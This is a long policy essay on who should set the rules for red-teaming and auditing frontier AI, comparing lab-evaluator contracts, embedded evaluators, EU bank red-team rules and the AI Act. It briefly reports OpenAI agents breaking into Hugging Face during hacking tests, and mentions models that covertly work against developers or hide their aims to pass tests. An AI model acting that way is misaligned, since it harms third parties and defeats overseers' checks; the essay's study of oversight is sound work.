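# Who should own the rules for red-teaming and auditing AI systems

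## Red-teaming, audits and who sets their terms today

Red-teaming and auditing are two ways of checking whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is as safe as its developer claims. Other industries have long used both. Banks pay specialists to break into their own networks, and outside accountants check company accounts. Both practices are newer in AI, and the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) still set most of the terms, including which outsiders may examine a model, how long they have, and how much they may publish.

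Legislators in Europe and the United States now have to decide whether some other body should write those rules. The candidates include government testing institutes, the authorities that enforce the European Union's AI Act, and central banks, which already run red-team schemes for the financial sector. Some people would prefer an industry-funded standards body, private verifiers approved by a state, or a regulator that oversees the auditors.

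### Red-teaming, evaluation and audit

Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system, as an adversary or a careless user would, to find failures before others do. From early March to late June 2024, OpenAI gave successive versions of GPT-4o to more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. In the last of four phases, they used the full iPhone app. Red-teaming produces a list of failures, and a short list may only mean that the attackers lacked time or skill.

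An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives as one example the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on laboratory virology from the nonprofit SecureBio. Every model gets the same questions, so readers can compare models' scores.

In an audit, someone other than the developer checks whether the developer's claims, systems and practices meet a stated standard. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, carried out a small audit of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR read a private version of the published risk report, along with other internal data, and compared Anthropic's claims with the early warning threshold the company had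 set itself. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Evaluations can supply evidence for an audit, but an audit should cover more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine how a company protects its models from theft, uses them internally and makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They sort audits into four levels of assurance by how much the auditor must take on the company's word. They judge that the best current practice reaches only the lowest level and that the upper two are not yet feasible.

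Any such check needs a tested firm, a tester and a rule owner, which is the body that writes, maintains and coordinates the common rules, whether or not it carries out the tests. In the review of the risk report, METR was the tester and Anthropic was the tested firm. Anthropic was also in effect the rule owner, because the threshold was its own and it had the right to redact what METR published.

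### Eight tasks that a scheme must assign

Somebody has to do each of the following, and one body can hold several of them.

1. **Write the standard:** what testers must examine, and what counts as a failure.
2. **Decide which firms must undergo a test, and when:** before a release, at fixed intervals, after an incident.
3. **Admit testers:** judge who is competent and independent enough to do the work. Formal recognition of this kind is accreditation.
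4. **Choose the tester for a given test.** A firm with a free choice from an approved list can still pick the gentlest name on it.
5. **Pay** for the tester's time, and for the computing power that the tests consume.
6. **Secure access** to models, records and staff, over the firm's objections if need be.
7. **Receive the results,** in full or in an edited version.
8. **Act on them:** order a repair, delay a release, impose a penalty, or decide that nothing need happen.

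### Testing by contract

According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that give outsiders access to non-public material typically do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These contracts leave the developer considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. In November 2025, OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its own agreements. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and may use their results for non-commercial research, but only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the tester's own work product and the terms of the contract. A tester who found something alarming in an unreleased model would therefore need OpenAI's written consent to tell anyone outside the company.

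OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and can point to reports by METR and others that came out after such a review. It offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline, and it says that no payment depends on the result.

A developer that dislikes a tester's report can leave that tester out of the next round. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on two recent laws about AI auditors, says evaluators admit to her that they are careful because they want the companies "to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Her account is second-hand, but the incentive exists whether or not any particular tester has yielded to it. Bond-rating agencies before 2008 are an unhappy precedent, since the sellers of the bonds could choose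 among them.

Investigators also have little time. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, which two further invitations extended to six. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. There was so much material that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

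### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has continuing access inside an AI company, rather than testing a model once before release. The idea was a proposal until 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised such access and called on the industry to slow down and let outsiders verify that it was doing so. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could still redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised "employee-like access" the same month.

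OpenAI followed with its programme on 16 November, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four assessors and published protocols on scope, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US president.

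The four have different jobs. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess whether OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for deception and similar misbehaviour, catch what they should. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's engagement looks a lot like contract work. Nothing in the published description seems to make it an audit.

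The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Set against the eight tasks, they look like this:

| Task | Who holds it in the Transluce pilot |
|---|---|
| Write the standard | OpenAI wrote the general protocols; Transluce has negotiated its own terms and will document them using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum |
| Decide who undergoes a test, and when | OpenAI volunteered; the two sides agreed on six weeks from early December |
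| Admit testers | OpenAI reviews and approves each embedded staff member |
| Choose the tester | OpenAI |
| Pay | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |
| Secure access | OpenAI rules on every request for more; Transluce can appeal to executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Receive the results | The committee gets the full findings; the public gets a version after redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |
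| Act on them | OpenAI; the terms give no outside body a role |

Critics quickly compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. In a footnote noticed by Mother Jones, OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The critics are right about access, and the best evidence comes from Transluce, a party to the agreement, which states outright that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

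Still, the pilots improve on the 2025 contracts in one respect. The terms of those contracts were secret, whereas Transluce can report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months, obtained similar rights. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it calls them "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the deal. Readers of the eventual reports should at least be able to see where the gaps are.

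Anthropic, by contrast, chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, for its embedded programme and pays Accenture directly, CNBC (2026) reported. Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money to try out parts of the idea.

METR's largest piece of work at Anthropic began before the September pledge and was separate from it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR could interview staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at roughly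 twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for that estimate. The agreement allowed METR to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings relied on it, but not to show the evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

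The exercise was still useful, because readers of only the public version of Anthropic's report could not have known how close the company thought it was to doubling its research speed. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and it described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

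### The dismissals at OpenAI

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors need people to talk to above all. A dispute at OpenAI has made such conversations more delicate.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, CNBC reported. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak up and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third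 parties. OpenAI disputed this characterisation and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

The public statements do not show which account is right, and both may describe the same conduct. Where the company alone decides what counts as sensitive, an employee can break a policy by speaking frankly to an evaluator.

OpenAI's November terms define the boundary more formally, but the company still controls it. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, though assessors may ask OpenAI to approve others. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report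 the refusal. An outside rule owner could at least specify in advance what staff may tell an evaluator, and protect those who comply.

### Small testers and large developers

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. CNBC reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are only roughly comparable because commitments are not yet receipts. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round. The leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. By that standard, no evaluator the size of METR or Vals AI could audit a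 whole frontier company.

Donations give testers some independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation or from Anthropic for its eleven weeks there, although Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But a tester that lives on grants still needs the developer to give it access. Jefferson Public Radio reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter this autumn that addresses dependence on developers for both money and access. They urged companies to rely on evaluators with full editorial control and disclosed conflicts of interest, and suggested admitting several groups at once, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. A developer would then find it harder to punish one group quietly.

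### Why a seller of tests makes a poor rule owner

Testers know the work best, but if they wrote the rules instead of developers, they would have a commercial interest in what those rules required. A rule that requires a certain method creates a market for whoever offers it, and a rule on testers' qualifications can shut out competitors who work in another way.

Apollo Research shows how a tester can have a stake in the rules without any sign of bad faith. It argues that third-party "training-run assessments" should become a standard part of frontier AI safety, and says openly that it intends to conduct them. In these assessments, the tester studies intermediate versions of a model, the rewards that shaped it and the developer's response to warning signs during training. The technical case is respectable, because a model that has learned to hide its aims might pass every test of the finished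 version. But Apollo would gain if a rule owner agreed, and it would not be well placed to judge whether a cheaper method caught the same failures or when its own method had become outdated. The same caution applies, more weakly, to the proposals by Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that test models.

Testers should still help draft the standards, because they know which requests for access a company can meet and which measurements are meaningless. A standard on working conditions, such as the one Transluce will use to document its pilot, also carries less risk than one on methods, because the public and the testers both want wide access and free publication. Their interests conflict most over the choice of technique and over who else may enter the market.

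### The developers' case

Developers have reasons for wanting to keep control, and some of them are good. They have expertise and equipment that outsiders lack. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model for harmful ability to learn how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the infrastructure to do this. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and results. OpenAI changed the process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. For a test of this kind, having outsiders review the developer's work may be more useful than having them run a weaker version themselves.

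Contracts are also quick to arrange. OpenAI announced its four assessors nine weeks after Altman's promise, though no law required it, and Mowshowitz, who is critical of the terms, credits the company for that. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in the Jefferson Public Radio report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law.

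Secrecy is another difficulty. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and worsen the risks that concern METR. Security raises a similar difficulty, because some tests need versions of a model with the safeguards removed, and anyone with access to such a version could leak it.

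These arguments justify less control than developers now have. The point about expertise is a reason for the company's engineers to help run difficult tests, but not for the company to pick the examiner. McCandlish's point about secrets supports limits on what the public reads, but the developer need not be the only one to hold the full report, since a public authority with secure premises could keep a copy. Someone outside the company also needs to see the redacted passages. Amodei's pledge and Apollo's terms both forbid redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and a reader of the edited text cannot tell whether the company has complied. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that she expects redactions to be more a political and commercial question than a technical one.

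The argument about speed is harder to answer, because a public rule owner would need time to recruit staff and write standards while the models changed. Neither company defends the present arrangement as permanent. Anthropic has written that money for evaluators should in the long term come from pooled or government sources. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has written that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, CNBC reported.

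## Central banks as owners of red-team rules: TIBER-EU and DORA

In European finance, public authorities write the rules for red-teaming and oversee the tests, while banks hire outside specialists to break into their systems. A team at the authority approves the specialists' plan, follows the attack week by week and confirms at the end that the bank kept to the rules. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to undergo such a test, normally every three years.

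The legal term is threat-led penetration test (TLPT), meaning a controlled attack on a firm's live systems, based on intelligence about real attackers. An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system, while TLPT testers target the whole firm and may deceive its staff or try to enter its buildings as well as hack its computers.

### From voluntary schemes to EU law

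The Bank of England developed an early scheme of this kind, CBEST. According to *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks*, a 2026 study by Malta's financial regulator (MFSA), CBEST is regulator-led and its service providers need accreditation from CREST, an industry body. In 2017, the Dutch central bank published a guide of its own for core payment institutions.

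The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks then developed a common framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), and published it in May 2018. The first edition of the *TIBER-EU Framework* warned that incompatible national schemes could burden firms, expose sensitive information unnecessarily and produce inconsistent results. Each country's authorities could decide whether to adopt the framework and, if they did, whether to make participation voluntary or mandatory for firms. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* lists 20 countries that have adopted it, including non-EU countries such as Norway and Iceland.

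The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which the EU adopted in December 2022, made the tests compulsory for selected firms. It also required the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets to draft detailed standards in line with TIBER-EU and with the ECB's agreement. Their draft became the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which applies directly in every member state and sets out what a test must achieve. TIBER-EU remains a non-binding handbook on how to run one.

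Firms have been undergoing voluntary TIBER tests since 2018, because the central banks did not wait for a law. DORA began to apply nearly seven years after the first edition of TIBER-EU, which seems to support the developers who say public rule-making is too slow for AI. However, the voluntary tests gave the authorities practical experience to draw on by the time legislators made testing compulsory. The 12-week minimum for the attack, for example, comes from earlier TIBER tests.

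### Which authority is in charge

Article 26(9) of DORA allows a member state to designate a single public authority in the financial sector to handle these tests nationally. If it does not, the authority that already supervises the firm under DORA is responsible. Article 26(10) lets that authority delegate some or all of the tasks to another national authority in the financial sector.

The ECB is the test authority for the banks it supervises directly, known as significant institutions, even where a member state has designated its own test authority. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the ECB identifies the banks and assigns each test either to its own team or to a team at a national supervisor or central bank. A national team acts on the ECB's behalf, and the ECB remains ultimately responsible.

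National arrangements vary. In Italy, the central bank, the securities regulator and the insurance regulator produced a joint guide, which they updated in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *IVASS publishes first update to national TIBER-IT cybersecurity framework* (2025). In Austria, the test manager releases the document defining a test's scope in consultation with the firm's competent authority, according to the FMA's *DORA*.

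The 2018 framework advised that one authority should preferably own the programme. That authority would write the national guide, organise the programme and coordinate the other bodies involved, and one of its board members would take personal ownership of the work. The authority's board, ideally that of the central bank, had to adopt the scheme formally. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) still requires the board to adopt the scheme, but its advice on ownership refers only to senior management.

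The ECB also hosts a Knowledge Centre that trains the authorities, monitors national versions of the framework and revises the common text. The rules therefore have owners at both the European and national levels. A national authority can adapt its guide to local law and institutions, but cannot drop a mandatory requirement without losing recognition elsewhere.

The European Commission strongly encourages authorities, unless they lack the staff or expertise, to keep the officials who manage a test from supervising the same firm while the test runs. This separation protects confidentiality and lets the firm treat the test as a chance to learn. Once the test is over, however, the regular supervisors of significant banks assess the results and the plan for repairs, so a bank knows that its supervisor will hear of any weaknesses it exposes.

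### One test, from notification to attestation

The authority first decides which firms to test. By default, these include banks that regulators have classed as systemically important, the largest trading venues and insurers, the clearing houses and depositories that serve securities markets, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. The authority can exempt a firm whose technological risk or importance to financial stability does not justify a test, and can add others, such as crypto companies.

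After the authority notifies the firm, the firm appoints a small control team to manage the test. The people who defend the firm's networks, the blue team, must not know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. Everyone involved refers to the test by a code name where possible.

The control team then writes a scope document that lists all the firm's critical or important functions, explains why each is in or out of the test, and proposes "flags", the objectives the attackers will try to reach. The firm's management body approves the document before the authority does.

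A threat intelligence provider, which must be independent of the firm, then studies the firm as an attacker would. The provider looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the firm's own, vulnerable software and revealing posts by employees. It also works out who might want to attack the firm and how. Its report must cover attacks that interrupt a service, corrupt data and expose confidential information. The head of the control team picks at least three scenarios from the provider's proposals. At most one of the chosen scenarios may be based on a hypothetical future threat.

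The red team turns these scenarios into a plan and attacks. If it gets stuck, the control team can offer a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so the testers can spend their remaining time on the later stages. The systems are live, so a mistake could interrupt payments or damage data. The head of the control team can suspend the test if the danger becomes too great.

The blue team learns of the attack once it is over. The attackers and the blue team write separate reports, then replay the attack together and try variations. For each shortcoming, the firm must write a remediation plan with the root cause, the proposed fix, the staff responsible and the expected completion date.

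Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the firm conducted the test according to the rules. TIBER-EU has no pass or fail, and the attestation does not certify that the firm is secure. A firm can receive one even if the testers reached every flag, and the authority can refuse one if the test was badly run, even if the firm kept the testers out.

The regulation sets these limits, except for the length of the intelligence phase, where it gives a typical figure:

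| Stage | Time allowed | What the authority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Initial plan | Within 3 months of notification | Whether the plan and control team are adequate |
| Scope | Within 6 months of notification | Whether to approve the scope |
| Hiring of providers | Before the testing phase | Whether they meet the legal criteria |
| Threat intelligence | Typically about 4 weeks | Whether to approve the report |
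| Active red-teaming | At least 12 weeks | Whether to approve the attack plan and later changes |
| Red team's report | Within 4 weeks of the attack's end | Whether it contains the required information |
| Blue team's report and joint replay | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end | Whether the report contains the required information |
| Summary and remediation plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that both reports are complete | Whether to approve the summary |
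| Attestation | No fixed deadline | Whether the test met the requirements |

A firm with a four-week intelligence phase and the shortest permitted attack would need about 60 weeks, plus time for the authority's own reviews, if it used all the time allowed for the other steps. Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), allows the competent authority to ask for tests more or less often than every three years, depending on the firm's risk profile and circumstances.

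### The firm hires the testers, and the authority can refuse them

The tested firm chooses and pays for both the threat intelligence provider and the red team. For significant banks, the ECB states that the control team arranges and budgets for the procurement. This resembles the arrangement that made the AI contracts suspect, but here the firm has less freedom in several ways.

Before signing a contract, the firm must show the authority that the providers meet the legal criteria. External testers need insurance against misconduct and negligence, and at least five references from earlier penetration or red-team tests. Their team must include a manager with five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. Article 27 of DORA, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also requires testers to hold certification from an accreditation body in a member state or follow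 a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. The firm cannot hire a provider that the authority thinks falls short.

During the test, the authority's officials receive a report at least once a week, and the control team must give them any test information they request. Transluce has no such right at OpenAI. If a significant bank breaks the rules and does not correct the problem, the ECB can end the test and require the bank to repeat it. The ECB can also refuse the attestation, for instance if somebody told the blue team about the test.

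The veto does not stop a bank from picking the most lenient of several qualified testers. Because the test isn't graded, the bank gains little from a flattering report that leaves its weaknesses in place. But it still has some reason to want one, since supervisors read the findings and every serious finding leads to work that the bank must plan and pay for. The 12-week minimum and the weekly reports also help, because a red team would find it hard to hide a lack of effort for that long from officials who understand the work.

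The public sees very little of this, because testers may not disclose results without authorisation and the regulation does not require anyone to publish the findings. Secrecy makes sense when the findings describe ways into a bank's systems, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether an authority has been too lenient.

### When a firm may use its own staff

The rules on internal testers have loosened since 2018. Under the original chapter on *Adoption and implementation of TIBER-EU*, authorities would recognise a test only if independent outside providers carried it out. DORA lets some firms use their own red-teamers with the authority's approval, as long as they use external testers for every third test. Significant banks may use only external testers. For other firms, a mixed team counts as internal, so adding one outsider does not meet the requirement for an external test.

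Internal testers must have worked for the firm, or for a technology provider in the same group, for at least 12 months. The firm also needs a policy on their competence and conflicts of interest. The threat intelligence provider must be external even when the red team is internal, so someone outside the firm always helps decide which attacks are plausible.

The 2025 framework is stricter than the law on internal testers, allowing them only in exceptional circumstances. The ECB notes that a bank's own staff already know what its defences can detect, and may have grown used to its systems and habits. It recommends adding at least one experienced outside test manager to an internal team. An AI developer's staff would have the same advantage and the same blind spots when testing their own model.

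### One test for several countries

Mutual recognition lets authorities in different countries rely on a single test of a bank. Without it, a bank with branches in five countries might face a separate test from each of five authorities. The other authorities can see from the attestation that the lead authority oversaw the test and found that it met the common requirements.

The bank's home authority normally leads the test. Before the attack begins, it decides which other authorities to involve, based on where the bank runs its critical functions. Each of those authorities has 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign its own test manager. Observers receive the scope, the summary of findings, the remediation plan and the attestation. The lead authority can limit the number of participants if the test would otherwise become unmanageable.

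Firms can also share a test. Companies in one group that use the same systems may undergo a joint test. Several financial firms that depend on the same outside technology supplier may undergo a pooled test, which must include the supplier's systems in at least one scenario. In both cases, each firm normally remains responsible for its own risk assessment and for following the procedure.

In 2018, the tested firm's board and its two providers were to sign the attestation, and the lead authority confirmed separately that it had overseen the test. Now the authority issues the attestation. A foreign regulator is more likely to trust a document from another regulator than one signed by the firm and the companies it paid.

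Recognition also gives the rule owner a useful sanction. A firm that loses its attestation cannot use the test result to satisfy anyone else, even though it may learn just as much from completing the attack.

### Too few testers

Rules of this kind depend on a supply of people who can attack a bank safely. In the 2024 consultation on the EU standards, many respondents considered the criteria for providers too strict, given how few providers were on the market. Firms that must pay for tests benefit from looser criteria, so their complaints alone would not prove much. But according to the MFSA, a May 2026 Bank of Italy paper on the Italian market for cybersecurity testing identified a shortage of skilled professionals and market concentration, both signs of a limited supply of providers.

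The MFSA gives no figures from the Italian study, which covers one country, so the size of the shortage across Europe remains unclear. It also considers the requirement for references difficult to meet, because compulsory tests are so new that few providers can show previous work on them. Experience from the voluntary TIBER tests may count, as may ordinary penetration and red-team work.

In June 2026, the MFSA examined whether experience from four schemes outside the EU could help a tester qualify. It found that CBEST and a Canadian scheme were closest to TIBER-EU, mainly because authorities take a direct part in those tests. The schemes in Hong Kong and Singapore matched TIBER-EU less well. The MFSA did not declare any of the four equivalent, and authorities must still assess each provider individually.

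The regulation also allows a firm, in exceptional circumstances, to hire providers that miss some of the criteria, provided it records the shortfall and takes measures against the resulting risks. This keeps the programme running but lowers the standard somewhat. An authority will also find it harder to use its veto if it knows a bank has no other tester available.

### What carries over to AI

The division of labour is the part of TIBER-EU and DORA that carries over best to AI. An authority can own the rules for red-teaming without employing a red team, as long as it has a few officials who can tell a good attack plan from a poor one. The European Commission wants these officials to be able to challenge the testers' proposals, and reports that assigning at least two of them to each test has proved valuable. The tested company can still pay the testers. Anthropic pays Accenture much as a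 bank pays its red team, but no public authority can reject Accenture or insist on a minimum duration for its work.

Part of the method could also apply to AI companies almost unchanged. TIBER-EU is designed so that other sectors can use it, and an AI developer has networks, staff and secrets, as a bank does. Its most valuable secret is the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. A threat-led test could show whether an attacker would reach that file and whether anyone would notice. The red team might also imitate one of the company's own AI agents acting outside its instructions. The attack on Hugging Face makes it useful to know how quickly a developer's security staff would detect such an agent and whether they could stop it.

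Testing a model's behaviour is more open-ended than testing a firm's defences under TIBER-EU. TIBER-EU testers know in advance which flags they want to reach, but nobody can list beforehand all the ways a model might fail, which include giving dangerous advice, deceiving its user and helping with a crime. An authority could keep the approvals and the weekly reports, but it would need other experts to define a thorough test of a model.

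Less is also known about attackers in AI than in banking. Banks have long experience of thieves and hostile states, which is why at least two of the three scenarios must reflect known threats. For AI, some of the most serious scenarios involve abilities that no model has yet used to cause harm. If the owner of the AI rules copied the limit of one hypothetical scenario per test, it would exclude much of what it ought to examine.

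The timetable would need even more change. A bank's critical functions change slowly enough that a test every three years is informative, but an AI developer can replace its best model several times during the 60 weeks that one TLPT may take. A long test might still suit the developer's security and internal practices, while each important model could get a shorter one.

AI also has fewer testers. If banks struggle to find qualified red-teamers in an established industry, requiring five years' experience and five references would exclude many capable evaluators of frontier models. It might then be hard to turn down any of the few firms that qualified.

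Finally, a bank stays open during and after its test, and the authority does not have to decide whether the bank may start trading. With a new frontier model, somebody has to decide whether the company may release it, or even keep using it internally. An attestation that the test followed the rules would not answer that question, and TIBER-EU has no threshold that an AI authority could adopt.

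## The European AI Office and the national authorities under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to keep an AI model off the EU market under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The central banks behind TIBER-EU never had to decide whether a product could be sold. The Act also requires developers to red-team their most capable models, but it does not explain how, and the code of practice that fills in the detail leaves most of the choices to the developers.

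### Who supervises models and who supervises systems

The Act treats models and systems separately. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many kinds of task, and other companies build products on them. The European Commission supervises these models through its AI Office.

An AI system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. National authorities supervise most systems, including the "high-risk" ones used in areas such as hiring, education and border control, or as safety parts in machines. If a bank uses a high-risk system in its financial services, the bank's financial supervisor normally oversees it. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office also supervises systems that a developer builds on its own model, and those inside the largest online platforms and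 search engines.

### The duty to test a model

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most capable and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

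The Act does not supply the standardised protocols. The closest thing to them is a voluntary code, published in July 2025, whose safety chapter is the work of outside experts who chaired its drafting groups. In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require signatories to examine at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
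- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model and decides whether the danger is acceptable. The tests must be reproducible and must try to bring out everything the model can do, at least as skilfully as a plausible attacker would. The developer must also test whether its safeguards withstand attack. It must do all this before putting the model on the market. During development, lighter automated tests are enough, at points the developer chooses.

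The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory to the Code writes a framework with its own risk levels, justifies them, and sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it measured the company against a threshold Anthropic had set. A developer can comply fully with the Code and still be measured against its own thresholds, although an official can now read the framework and object.

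Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

### When an outsider must test the model

The first draft of the Code gave the AI Office a larger role. It listed the office among the bodies that could test a model before release, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported. The final version instead requires the developer to find "independent external evaluators" to work alongside its own testers.

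These evaluators must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. They need secure systems and expertise in the risk concerned, and must agree to protect trade secrets. The Code does not forbid fees or state how large a fee would create financial dependence.

The Code's terms of access are better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts. Where appropriate, evaluators should see the model's internal calculations and written reasoning, and should be able to test a version with as few safeguards as possible. They should also get enough computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, though this is not a fixed minimum. The developer may not store or analyse what evaluators type or how the model responds without their permission, so it cannot secretly learn the test questions.

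A developer can avoid outside testing in two situations. The first is when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which may be one that was already on the market when the Code appeared or one that has since gone through the full assessment. The new model must meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
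3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

This exception makes sense for a small, cheap model based on an older one. A new flagship should rarely qualify, since it will normally score higher. But the developer makes the comparison and judges which gains are minor.

The second exception applies when the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model. EU banks also face a shortage of testers, but a bank that cannot find a fully qualified red team must still undergo the test. Because AI evaluators are so scarce, the second exception could easily become the more important of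 the two.

The AI Office does not have to approve the evaluator or the test plan in advance. It receives the developer's report on the model after the tests are over and can then challenge the report's reasoning.

### The Commission's power to run its own evaluation

*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office examine a model directly for two reasons. The office can check whether the developer is complying with the Act if written requests for information have not settled the question. It can also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. In either case, the office first consults the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

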